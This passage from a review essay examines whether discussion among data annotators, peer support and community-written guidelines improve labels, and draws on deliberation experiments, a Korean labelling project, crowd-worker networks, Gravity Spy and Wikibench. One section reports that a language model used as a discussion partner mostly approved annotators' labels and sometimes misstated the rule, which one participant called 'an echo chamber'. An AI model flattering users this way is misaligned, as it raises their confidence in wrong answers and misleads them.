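| Reconsider | Wrote at least one more comment, then privately chose either label or "irresolvable" |
| Review | Saw everyone's final choice and explained why the group had or hadn't agreed |

Without the option to answer "irresolvable", people may settle on a label just to finish. The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group ended up with the same one of the two original labels.

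The researchers expected disagreements about sarcasm to be harder to resolve, since nobody had defined sarcasm. After accounting for the reasons people gave for disagreeing, they found that sarcasm cases were if anything easier, though the difference wasn't significant. The reasons predicted better than the type of case whether a group would reach agreement. Groups were less likely to resolve a case if members blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Groups of three had about half the odds of resolving a case that pairs had. The pairs were groups that had lost a member. The difference may be because three people have to coordinate more, or because one more person has to agree.

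On the sentences with known answers, people who had discussed their disagreements scored significantly higher than they had at the start. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, reanalyzed the published data and found that accuracy across 1,003 labels had risen only from 47.2 to 48.9 percent. Their count includes labels that nobody disputed and so nobody discussed. Both results matter to a project, because discussion may improve the labels people discuss a good deal but the dataset as a whole very little.

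### Is it the discussion or the second look?

Besides hearing each other's arguments, annotators who discuss a label get a second chance to think about it, learn that somebody disagrees, and put their own reasons into words. Any of these could improve the label even if the arguments were worthless.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested two of these explanations. They had 24 people reconsider their labels with no new information and 26 reconsider after learning who had disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably, and the people who took part in discussions did better than both. This is the best evidence that the conversation itself helps, but a gain of a few points could easily go undetected in groups this small.

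A gain of that size is plausible. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people a task again with an earlier answer to it and let them keep or change that answer, without any discussion. Average accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics rose from 83 to 88 percent, and people's guesses at film review scores got closer to the true scores. Some participants saw their own earlier answer and others saw a stranger's. These averages combine both groups, so part of the gain may come from seeing someone else's answer.

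Scoring rules can also raise measured accuracy without anyone correcting a label. Schaekermann and colleagues left out labels that people had changed to "irresolvable" when measuring accuracy, because these were neither right nor wrong. Under this rule, someone who gets six of ten sentences right and then calls two of the other four irresolvable goes from 60 percent accuracy to 75 percent, or six out of eight. Khadar and colleagues counted 61 labels changed to "irresolvable" in the relation task and roughly 140 switched to the opposite answer, so the omission could matter.

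A fair test would assign people at random to groups that each add one ingredient:

| Group | What it adds | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | Time to think again | Schaekermann and colleagues; partly Tao and colleagues |
| Told of the split | Knowing that others disagree | Schaekermann and colleagues |
| Written defence | Having to explain a label | Partly Drapeau and colleagues |
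| Counter-argument | Somebody else's reasons | Drapeau and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Live discussion | The chance to reply | Chen and colleagues; Schaekermann and colleagues |

None of these experiments had all five groups. The groups would need the same items, pay and time, and their undecided answers would have to be treated the same way. A sixth group could skip discussion and use the money for more independent labels, since that is the alternative a project manager has.

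Whether discussion improves labels has to be judged by accuracy, or some other check from outside the group, because agreement almost has to rise when people talk until they agree. If three annotators persuade the other two that a running joke is an attack, agreement becomes perfect but the label is still wrong. Agreement is also a poor measure if annotators see a reference label before they answer. A project that wants to report inter-annotator agreement should calculate it from the labels people gave before any contact. It can also give the same case to several separate groups and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Schaekermann and colleagues did this with their most ambiguous cases, sending each to up to 16 groups.

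### Following the group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. The right answer was obvious, but about a third of the replies repeated the actors' answer. Sarcasm is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so annotators who discuss it may be even more easily swayed by the group.

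Arguments can mislead people too. While testing an early version of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues found that bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments led to adopt one. In a later experiment, they wrote some of the opposing arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46 percent of the time after reading the researchers' arguments, compared with 20 percent after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the correct answer. A persuasive writer who is wrong could therefore presumably mislead many workers. Final accuracy was still higher with the researchers' arguments, at 80 percent compared with 71 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

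Chess puzzles give an idea of how often discussion makes answers worse, because a computer can rank the moves. In *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), people chose a move alone, discussed the puzzle in small groups, and then chose again individually. A choice scored 1 for the best of five moves, ½ for the second best, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but 114 of the 321 discussions lowered the group's score, while 157 raised it and 50 left it unchanged. Scores improved most on tactical puzzles, where a player can demonstrate a winning sequence move by move, and showed no clear gain on endgames. Groups also tended to gain more when their members' first answers differed widely in quality, probably because somebody had a good answer to share. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without talking, so discussion may not account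 for all of the average gain.

Schaekermann and colleagues believe that their procedure discouraged groupthink, the tendency to agree with the group and suppress doubts. When two people faced one dissenter, the group settled on the majority's label about half the time. The other half includes both cases where the dissenter won and cases that were never resolved. The split would still have been even if the majority had won 68 of the 136 cases and the dissenter 8, with 60 unresolved.

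Their results on dominant speakers are harder to explain. Groups in which one person wrote much more than the others were more likely to agree, and their agreed label was more likely to be correct. Perhaps the person who knew the rule did most of the explaining. The researchers hadn't expected this result, and it is only a correlation, so it is weak evidence for letting one person dominate the discussion.

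In studies of numerical estimates, sharing answers has improved accuracy in some cases but not others. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues had Swiss students estimate facts about their country over several rounds. Seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of answers and made the students more confident, but the group's average got no better. Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in 2017 that exchanging estimates improved the group's average when everyone had equal influence, because people with less accurate estimates revised them more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. In 2018, Navajas and colleagues reported that in a crowd of thousands in Buenos Aires, the average of four small discussion groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's earlier individual answers.

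The last result suggests that annotators could discuss items in small groups and then combine the groups' answers, which would keep some independence. Fifteen people who talk until they agree produce one opinion. If they instead form five separate groups of three, and each group is right 75 percent of the time, a majority of the groups is right about 90 percent of the time. As with individual votes, this requires the groups' mistakes to be unrelated. Estimates also differ from labels because a high guess can offset a low one, while there is no useful midpoint between "attack" and "not an attack".

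### Keeping people's own opinions

Annotators should label each item before discussing it. Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for both sides before they answered, but this didn't make them more accurate. Recording labels before the discussion also shows who changed their mind, and those labels can still be used as independent votes if the discussion goes badly.

Schaekermann and colleagues had people argue in writing under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot". This hid their age, rank and tone of voice, but the chat window included a summary of the votes, so the dissenter could see that it was two against one. Cicero has people argue in pairs, so neither is outnumbered, at least within a conversation. In the older Delphi method, which planners use for forecasts, participants have no direct contact. They send their reasons to a facilitator, who summarises them for the next round.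 This reduces social pressure but gives the facilitator a lot of control over which reasons are passed on.

Final labels should be individual and hidden until everyone has answered, as they were in the four-stage procedure. Requiring a unanimous verdict would discard disagreement that the project may want to keep. Payment can undo these precautions. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus if everyone in a group chose the correct expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". But few cases had an expert answer, so they paid every group that agreed on one of the two labels. If annotators learn that agreement earns the bonus, they have a reason to give in.

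### When discussion is worth the cost

Each Cicero discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, while reading and answering a stored argument took 14. Chen and colleagues report that live discussion still gave better final labels after allowing for cost. However, it took much longer to correct individual answers. People in the live group averaged 7.7 discussions, or about 29 minutes, and each corrected roughly 1.3 of the seven or eight sentences they had labelled, or one every 22 minutes. People in the comparison group spent under four minutes each and corrected about 1.6 of 23 sentences, or one every two and a half minutes. Most of the extra time was spent waiting for a partner to reply, and a larger project or a system without live chat could reduce that wait.

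Discussions are also hard to schedule. More than a fifth of Schaekermann and colleagues' participants did not finish all four stages, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of 418 groups, mostly because too few people came back.

Discussing easy items can also make labels worse. Suppose discussion corrects 40 percent of wrong labels and spoils 10 percent of right ones:

| Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after |
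|---|---|
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% |

In practice, people are less likely to abandon a right answer when the item is easy, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. But when more labels are already right, discussion can introduce more errors and correct fewer. Chen and colleagues recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, but say that for ordinary training data, a larger number of noisier labels may be a better use of the budget.

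Discussing only the items on which annotators disagree misses the mistakes they all make. If three annotators each independently have a 60 percent chance of misreading a sarcastic comment, all three will misread it about 22 percent of the time, and they won't discuss it because their labels agree.

Disagreement also has more than one cause. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate people who are each unsure from people who are sure of different things. Instead of one score, every annotator marks a range of acceptable scores. An item's ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Its disagreement depends on how far the ranges overlap compared with what chance would produce:

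agreement with a colleague = share of my range that the colleague's range covers − width of the colleague's range

Disagreement is the negative of this figure, which is summed over a person's colleagues and averaged over annotators. On a scale of toxicity from 0 to 1, two annotators might mark two comments like this:

| Comment | First range | Second range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
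| "You people never learn" | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Nice edit" | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The annotators discuss the first comment. Neither has a firm opinion to defend about the second, so they need to see the conversation around it instead.

In Judgment Sieve, the discussion produces a new guideline for everyone instead of a label for one item. For instance, one group proposed that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic. The researchers added the proposals to the instructions and had new annotators rate the toxicity of 50 online comments and the similarity of 50 word pairs. On the most disputed tenth of the items, disagreement fell by 11.2 percent for the comments and 22.2 percent for the word pairs. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

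A tenth of 50 items is only five, and items with extreme disagreement tend to look less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed. As a partial check on this, another set of fresh annotators rated the same items with added context but no new guidelines, and their disagreement didn't fall significantly. So the guidelines probably did help with the disputed items, but they weren't cheap. Chen and Zhang paid 40 people $20 each for an hour of discussion, which produced 11 guidelines at about $73 each before bonuses. That could be good value if the guidelines improve thousands of labels, but these were either narrow or vague.

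Models can help find the items worth an expert's time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with a project in which two experts had met weekly for six months to label tutoring sessions and revise their guidelines. They had six language models apply the earliest version of the guidelines to 6,595 remarks, then picked out the remarks on which the models disagreed most. Experts labelled some of these and gave reasons, which a language model used to rewrite the guidelines. Models using the new version matched the two experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for models using the version produced by the six months of meetings.

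The meetings may still have been useful. They produced the agreed labels used to judge both versions, and the reasons came from people who already knew the task. The test also measured how well models follow the guidelines, while people may find the experts' own version easier to use.

### Discussing a label with a language model

Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partner with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. They instructed it to question annotators about their reasons without drawing on outside knowledge or pushing an answer. Each of 133 people labelled one review for sarcasm and one sentence about where someone lived or died, discussed both labels with the model, and then labelled them again. The researchers compared the results with data from the 2018 experiment.

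| Sentences with known answers | Questions from a model | Human discussion (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 71 | 1,003 |
| Accuracy at the start | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy at the end | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| Score for always answering "not expressed" | 63.4% | 74.3% |

The final gap is 16 points, but more than 6 of those existed before anyone talked to the model. The groups also differ in ways that favour the model. Everyone in the new study discussed both of their labels, while the 2018 figures include labels that nobody discussed. The mix of sentences also differed, as the last row shows. No group in the new study took a second look without the model, so the model's own contribution is unknown. The 11-point gain amounts to eight labels.

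Another reason for caution is that the improvement came entirely from the 45 of 71 labels where the right answer was "not expressed". Correct answers rose from 20 to 29 on those labels and fell from 18 to 17 on the other 26. Khadar and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrongly told people that the sentence had to state the relationship outright. That mistake pushes people towards "not expressed", so it may have produced part of the improvement, and it would lower accuracy on sentences where the relationship is only implied.

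The share of labels that people gave with high confidence also rose, from 58 to 85 percent across the two tasks, even though more than a third of the checkable labels were still wrong. The model's most common type of message approved the annotator's label, and one participant called the exchange "an echo chamber". Annotators didn't have to wait for other people, but labelling and discussing two items still took about 15 minutes, which is longer per item than a Cicero discussion.

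Replacing the annotators as well as their partners with language models looks less promising. Tao and colleagues put five models through the same two rounds as their human participants. The models hardly improved on the mathematics questions, and all five got worse at guessing the film scores. The film guesses usually also got worse when the models revised one another's answers. The researchers suggest that a model rereading an answer without new information is mostly answering the question again. Two models from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern, though newer models may do better.

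Good questions generated by a model might prompt an annotator who knows a running joke to explain it in writing, but somebody still has to pass the explanation on to the other annotators.

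## Does support from fellow workers improve the work?

Annotators on a government labelling project in South Korea got explanations by asking each other questions in group chats, and team leaders took the hard questions to the person in charge of the guidelines. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) followed the project for three months and concluded that these teams should count as part of the loop.

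Peer support is help that annotators get from fellow annotators or team leaders while they work, such as answers, tips and encouragement. It doesn't have to concern a disputed item or lead anyone to revise a label. It could improve the labels, keep people in the job or make the job easier to bear, but evidence that it does one of these isn't evidence that it does the others. For example, a friendly team may have low turnover and still mislabel sarcastic comments.

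### Six employers and 1,763 categories

The Korean project ran from August to October 2020 and aimed to draw 7 million boxes around objects in 559 hours of television, mainly news and entertainment. For each clip, an annotator had to find at least six objects or actions, mark them and choose their labels from 1,763 categories. Many annotators kept lists of common labels in a notebook or spreadsheet.

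Six social enterprises hired the annotators. One recruited older people, another mostly women returning from a career break, and a third mainly women who had fled North Korea. You and colleagues analysed the work of 75 annotators, whose average age was 50. Each enterprise had a project leader and one to three managers, who trained people, answered questions and checked the finished labels. The leaders met the project's organisers once or twice a month and shared notes with their teams.

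The categories caused a lot of trouble. They distinguished pine from juniper even where the picture was too blurred to tell, but the only category for ships was "ferry". One woman from North Korea searched for "basket", found nothing and blamed her knowledge of South Korean words, but the category was missing. An annotator working alone can't easily tell a gap in the guidelines from a gap in their own knowledge. A colleague who has also searched for "basket" can quickly explain that the category doesn't exist.

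Only one team let the researchers read its chat, because the others had privacy concerns. Its 13 members were two managers, ten women and a man with autism, and they wrote about 1,100 lines in three months. They complained about tiredness and faults in the labelling tool, but also swapped tips. When people couldn't find six labels for a clip, managers helped them over video calls.

### The reporter in the firefighter's uniform

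One annotator asked in the chat how to label a reporter who was wearing a firefighter's uniform. A colleague thought it hardly mattered, since the model would learn the difference from the many other examples. A manager gathered opinions, asked the project manager and came back with the rule that if the person isn't holding a microphone, the label is "firefighter".

The question had become a guideline, and everyone in the chat could apply it to the next such clip instead of guessing alone.

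The rule makes the labels consistent, but not necessarily correct. The annotator already knew that this person was a reporter, but the rule changes the label to "firefighter" once the person puts the microphone down. A model trained on these labels could learn to label people as reporters only when they hold a microphone. The rule may still be reasonable, because an annotator who sees only a few seconds of video may have no better evidence.

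When a whole team follows one ruling, each annotator can become more accurate while the team's majority label becomes less accurate. Suppose five annotators are each right about a certain kind of comment 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If they all ask a team leader who is right 80 percent of the time and follow the answer, they agree 100 percent of the time, even when the leader is wrong. Each annotator's accuracy rises by 10 points, but the accuracy of the site's final label falls from 84 to 80 percent.

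### Adding the community to the loop

You and colleagues propose an "extended human-in-the-loop" model with three parties: the annotator, the machine, and a community of the annotator's colleagues, managers and leaders. Annotators take their doubts to the community and get answers and encouragement. The machine learns from the labels and shows annotators visible signs of progress as a reward. The community in this model helps people do the work, whereas the earlier "society-in-the-loop" proposal deals with the public's conflicting interests in what an algorithm does.

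By design, the model leaves out the organisation that orders the data. This is odd, because the manager had to ask the project manager before settling the firefighter question. Without that connection, people in the chat could only have offered an opinion.

Annotators noticed that the boxes had begun to follow moving objects more smoothly, and some concluded that their own labels were training the tool. The developers had actually updated it for other reasons. You and colleagues argue that even this misunderstanding motivated people. If so, a manager who knows the real reason benefits from leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected. A project could instead show annotators how a model performs before and after training on their labels.

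The study couldn't test the claim in the paper's title that AI would be less biased. It had no comparison group working without teams, and nobody trained a model on the labels to measure the model's bias. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't make a controlled comparison in a working project.

Their evidence that background affects labelling is also uncertain. Different people labelled different clips, and some groups produced far more labels than others. You and colleagues report that women chose more kitchenware labels, but they compare raw counts. Dividing by each group's total gives a more mixed picture:

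| Group | All labels | "Dish" per 10,000 labels | "Skillet" per 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 55 and over | 158,074 | 96 | 14 |
| Men 55 and over | 105,559 | 61 | 13 |
| Younger women | 330,790 | 86 | 12 |
| Younger men | 203,523 | 45 | 13 |

Women labeled dishes more often, but the difference almost disappears for skillets. The difference for dishes doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. A clip may contain thirty objects, so two people can each correctly label a different six.

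The analysis also leaves out the sixth enterprise, which employed people with developmental disabilities and held 39 of the project's 114 accounts. Its workers took turns on shared accounts, so the researchers couldn't separate one person's labels from another's. Many found it hard to choose six objects, and managers simplified the job by asking them to mark one thing, such as a head or a car, in many images. The figures therefore omit the people who probably needed the most help, although You and colleagues argue that communities make it possible for anyone to take part.

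The model's two goals, more varied labels and fewer subjective ones, can also conflict. In South Korea, a soldier's beret belongs under "military goods", while someone from North Korea may simply see a hat. If the team settles on "military goods", the labels become less subjective but also less varied, and the data loses the different view held by people the project recruited. You and colleagues recognise that annotators sometimes imitated each other and that a community can make their output more uniform. In the chat, one manager recommended "standing" as a handy label for making up the required six, which could lead to the same label on thousands of clips.

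A project reduces the conflict by deciding which questions need a common answer. For example, all annotators should know whether "basket" is a category, but they don't all have to notice the same six things in a kitchen.

### Weekly meetings

*Annotator in the Loop*, the project in which annotators helped to revise definitions during training, provides figures on agreement. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared its labels with an earlier set of similar size, for which crowd workers had followed a template and had no exchange with the people who set the task. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

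| Quality | Earlier crowd workers | Annotators with training and weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

The average rise of 0.248 is large, but the meetings were only one of several differences. The researchers interviewed the new annotators, selected them for their English and their ability to explain their reasoning, and paid them $15 to $18 an hour for 17 hours a week over ten weeks. They also used a model to find comments likely to show the six qualities. Alpha, like kappa, tends to be low when one answer is rare, so choosing comments this way could have raised the scores by itself.

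Their pilot studies suggest that better definitions account for some of the gain. In each of two pilots, 40 crowd workers rated comments without any meetings. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers had refined the definitions. Talking to annotators may therefore be most useful for finding out which definitions to rewrite, and the new definitions could also help people who never attended a meeting.

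In the weekly meetings, a researcher showed each group its agreement scores and the annotators talked through difficult comments. Weeks after training, they were still finding problems with the definitions, but the official wording no longer changed. One annotator wrote that the annotators had needed to devise more specific definitions as they went along. Such unwritten rules raise agreement among the people who made them, but a newcomer or another group won't know them. Having both groups label some of the same comments would show whether agreement between the groups is as high as agreement within them.

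The groups may also have agreed because their members had similar views. None of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or right-wing, although many of the comments were about politics. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues call for more varied annotators in future, and say that their method takes a lot of time and needs a highly skilled person to run it.

A single meeting requires far fewer resources. For *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) hired five political science students to divide French citizens' contributions to a national consultation into separate points. The students also marked which passages stated an opinion, proposed a solution or gave a reason. These categories are easy to confuse. For example, one citizen complained about frequent changes in speed limits and then listed seven limits along three kilometres of road. The list could be a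 reason or simply an observation.

After a third of the work, four of the five met to discuss contributions on which two people had differed widely. The fifth received a written report.

| Measure of agreement (1 is perfect) | Before the meeting | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the points they marked, all points pooled | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Overlap, averaged over contributions | 0.74 | 0.83 |
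| Same type of passage, mean | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Same type of passage, median | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The gains after the meeting were modest, though Lequeu and colleagues say that it greatly improved quality. By then each student had also practised on about 100 contributions, and practice alone might have had the same effect. Comparing the student who missed the meeting with the others would tell us more without a new experiment. If that student's agreement with the others rose as much as everyone else's, a written report may be enough.

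### Tips from other workers

The best-controlled test of peer support concerns speed. For *Crowd Coach*, Chiang, Kasunic and Savage (2018) built a browser extension that let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, leave each other tips of up to 100 characters. They randomly divided 90 beginners into three groups and had them transcribe three recordings of about 28 seconds each. One group saw no tips, one saw randomly chosen tips, and one saw tips that other workers had rated highly.

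| Group | Finished all three tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 26 of 30 | 263 seconds |
| Random tips | 26 of 30 | 284 seconds |
| Highly rated tips | 25 of 30 | 184 seconds |

Good tips cut the time by 30 percent. At the 60 cents paid for each transcription, that raises earnings from about $8.20 to $11.70 an hour. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Random tips didn't save any time, so the benefit came from selecting good tips, not just from showing advice. But everyone in a group saw the same tips for a given task, so the experiment tested only a handful of tips, and others might have done better or worse.

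When the researchers released the extension more widely, 96 people wrote 363 tips. Of these, 139 were about surveys and only 21 about tagging or labelling images. Popular tips recommended browser tools or described how to deal with particular employers. People paid by the task have good reason to share that kind of advice first, but it doesn't help annotators decide whether a comment like "Well, you would say that" is an attack.

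Ho and Yin's *Working in Pairs* (2018) tested whether talking to a fellow worker also improves later work. Two workers answered the same question separately, talked for up to two minutes and then answered again. They did better on the discussed tasks than people working alone, as in the experiments on deliberation. However, when they later worked alone on the same type of task, they did no better than people who had never had a partner. In a second experiment, on the nutritional content of food, later work improved only when the new tasks involved related ideas and an expert had given feedback after the discussion. Ho and Yin think the feedback was probably responsible. This suggests that annotators need someone to talk to and also an authoritative answer, which the Korean team leaders supplied.

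### Help that the platform doesn't record

Annotators who seem isolated may already be getting help. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, studied four platforms through surveys and 118 interviews in India. They found that workers helped each other open accounts, avoid scams, find well-paid tasks and do the work. One man kept a friend's handwritten list of keyboard shortcuts taped to the wall by his desk. A married couple passed tasks to each other according to who was better at them. A mother of two asked her sons to help her classify "adult content", and the platform would have recorded their judgments as hers.

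Only about 10 percent of the workers surveyed said that when they didn't understand a task's instructions, they usually asked on a forum or asked a friend or relative who did the same kind of work.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map these contacts across all of Mechanical Turk. They paid workers a dollar to choose a nickname, exchange it with any workers they knew and enter the nicknames they received. Of the 10,354 participants, 1,389 (13.4 percent) had at least one link. Almost 90 percent of the links involved communication through forums, and workers most often discussed tasks, such as which ones were worth doing.

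The other 86.6 percent were not all isolated. More than half of them also used forums, where they could read advice without knowing anyone. Some pairs who talked may not have exchanged nicknames.

Connected workers were more successful. Employers had approved 98.6 percent of their tasks on average, compared with 97.4 percent for the others, so their rejection rate was just over half that of the others. Amazon had given its "Masters" qualification to 11.4 percent of them and 6.9 percent of the rest. Yin and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Contact may help people do better work, or it may help them avoid employers who reject work unfairly. Skilled and ambitious workers may also be more likely to look for contacts.

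These networks complicate voting, because if three of five annotators have discussed an item, their matching labels aren't three independent opinions. Gray and colleagues therefore suggest separating tasks that allow collaboration from those that need independent answers, and they put training data for machine learning in the second group. They say employers could explicitly ban collaboration where it would do harm. But a complete ban would also stop people from asking what the instructions mean. A narrower rule would let annotators discuss the guidelines and invented examples at any time, but real items only after everyone had labelled them.

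Some platforms build in contact between workers. At LeadGenius, which supplied companies with business information, workers could chat with others on the same task and ask a junior manager questions during their shifts. The firm paid team leaders and junior managers for the time they spent answering, whereas workers on piece rates lose money when they stop to help a colleague. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) goes further, proposing that workers assess each other's work inside the marketplace so that their reputations depend less on employers.

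Not all workers want contact with their co-workers. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), workers on the platform Toloka gave an average of 2.71 out of 5 when asked whether they felt close to their co-workers. Some thought that contact would help them understand instructions or solve problems faster than technical support could, while others had no interest in it. An optional chat suits both groups better than compulsory meetings.

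### Does it keep people in the job?

You et al. credit the Korean teams with stopping people from giving up, and the chat does show members encouraging each other. But the researchers didn't measure how many people left, and the annotators had three-month contracts, which may have been enough to keep them.

On Mechanical Turk, 54.9 percent of connected workers had been active for more than a year, compared with 45.9 percent of unconnected ones. Contact may have encouraged them to stay, but people who stay longer also have more time to make contacts. In the Crowd Coach experiment, which randomly chose who got tips, almost the same number of workers finished in each group. The experiment involved only three short transcriptions, so this result is weak evidence about whether workers stay in a job.

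A better test would randomly assign new annotators to work with or without a team chat and count how many were still there after three months. If half of them normally stay, detecting a rise to 60 percent would take almost 400 people in each group. That is more than most annotation projects employ, but a large vendor could run the test.

Keeping the same annotators could improve a project's labels or make them worse, because the project retains both the annotators' knowledge of odd cases and their bad habits.

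### Well-being

The evidence on well-being comes mostly from content moderators, who often see violent or abusive material. Some annotators handle the same kind of material, so the findings are relevant to them, though the jobs differ.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed moderators at one company, 80 percent of whom replied. In that survey and the earlier study it repeated, between a quarter and a third of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

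Talking to colleagues may help. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a study by Spence and colleagues, which found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but not significantly lower among people who used them. This doesn't show that colleagues help more than therapists, because people usually seek treatment when they are already suffering, which can hide any benefit in a survey. The link with colleagues could also exaggerate the benefit of talking to them, since very distressed people may withdraw from company.

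There are still reasons to expect colleagues to be useful. Some moderators avoid counselling because they fear traumatising the counsellor with what they have seen, but a colleague has usually seen similar things already. An annotator who is bound by a confidentiality agreement and isolated from other annotators may also have nobody to talk to about the job.

Moderators of online mental health forums worry about saying something that makes a distressed person worse. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* recommends pairing them with a partner, letting them observe others and giving them regular supervision. This would let them discuss how to handle a difficult post and decide together, which could both support the moderator and improve the decision.

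In the *Annotator in the Loop* project, the weekly meetings gradually became check-ins on motivation and mental health. Even so, one annotator sometimes found the work "disillusioning and demoralizing". Annotators benefited from choosing how many hours to work, and some preferred batches that mixed hostile comments with kinder ones. Unlike support from colleagues, these measures change how much unpleasant material a person sees at a time.

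### Volunteers with a discussion board

Volunteer science projects have combined separate labelling with open discussion for years. In Gravity Spy, which started in 2016, volunteers sort pictures of brief bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors. Their labels train a model that helps choose which pictures volunteers see. The project runs on Zooniverse, a website where people usually submit their own label before opening the discussion of a picture. That order keeps the labels independent and still lets people ask about what they saw.

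The boards have helped most clearly in finding things that had no label. Zevin and colleagues reported in 2017 that Gravity Spy volunteers had identified new types of noise, including "Paired Doves" and "Helix", named after their shapes. In Galaxy Zoo, an earlier project, volunteers began collecting pictures of small, round, green objects in a forum thread, and astronomers later showed that these "Green Peas" were compact galaxies forming stars unusually fast. Votes alone would have been less useful to the scientists, because a tally of the pictures that Gravity Spy volunteers mark as "None of the Above" doesn't show which of them look alike.

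These cases show that discussion can improve a set of categories, but not that it makes ordinary labels more accurate. They also can't show that a discussion board keeps volunteers from leaving, since the people who post are probably the most committed to begin with. Paid annotators would have less reason to report a strange object if the report earned them nothing and a label that differed from the majority's could lower their approval rating. In Gravity Spy, a volunteer's proposal becomes an official category only if the project's scientists accept it.

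## What changes when a community decides what the labels mean?

In Gravity Spy and the Korean project, labellers could raise questions, but someone above them had the final say. Some projects go further and let users or citizens write the rules, or at least vote on them. This gives people outside the company or laboratory some power over what a model learns. It also raises questions that a team leader doesn't have to answer, such as who belongs to the group and what happens when its members want different things.

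### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, describes society in the loop as a human in the loop plus a social contract, an agreement by which people accept common rules. A pilot who supervises an autopilot has a goal that everyone on board shares. But the software of a driverless car may have to trade its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians, and a more attentive supervisor can't settle how to do so. According to Rahwan, society has to agree on how to weigh competing values and on who benefits and who loses. Speed limits already work like this. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but also all driving, so regulators set a compromise and adjust it over time.

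The extended model from the Korean study adds an annotator's colleagues to the loop, while Rahwan adds people who stand to gain or lose from the result. On the news site, regular commenters may want to be blunt, newcomers may want politeness, and politicians may object that the guidelines allow rude remarks about them. Even if nobody negotiated the guidelines, they favour some of these people over others.

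Rahwan suggests surveying people to find out what they want, using methods from voting theory to combine their preferences, and having auditors check that the software keeps to the agreement. One such survey, on dilemmas for driverless cars, had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. Rahwan expects this kind of loop to run slowly, more like public comment on a regulation than correcting a model's individual outputs.

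In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic objection that nobody can know enough to judge every question of policy. Rahwan grants much of this but replies that experts can only inform a society's values, not dictate them. Coyne also separates facts from values, and advises asking different people about each. But the two are hard to separate. People who don't know how common paracetamol overdoses are, for example, can't easily say what risk is acceptable.

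### How Wikipedia editors built their own test set

Wikipedia uses models to flag edits that may damage an article. An earlier labelling system, Wikilabels, gave each edit to one editor, on a separate website, with no way to discuss it. Its editors were therefore isolated, and each edit had only a single annotator. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, describe a replacement that works inside Wikipedia:

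1. An editor who is checking recent changes picks an edit to add to the dataset.
2. The editor labels it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. They can mark the label as low-confidence and add a note. Only they can change this individual label.
3. The first person's label also becomes the edit's "primary label", which is meant to express a consensus. If a later editor's label differs from it, a message suggests a discussion.
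4. Each edit has a page that shows everyone's labels, with a talk page attached. Anyone can change the primary label, and the system then notifies the earlier labellers. It doesn't take a majority vote, because Wikipedia's custom is that polls don't replace discussion.
5. Another page lists the whole dataset, can sort it by disagreement, and contains the definitions. Any editor can rewrite them.

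Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. Kuo and colleagues offered them $150 each, which some declined, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days.

The editors soon disagreed about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them. One thought the links made it hard to read, while another saw no real damage. They went on to debate what "damaging" meant, and replaced the researchers' one-sentence definition with a much fuller one. Under the new wording, annotators compare the article before and after the edit, not with the best edit someone could have made. An edit that makes the article neither better nor worse isn't damaging, but one that introduces false information is damaging even if it's neatly formatted.

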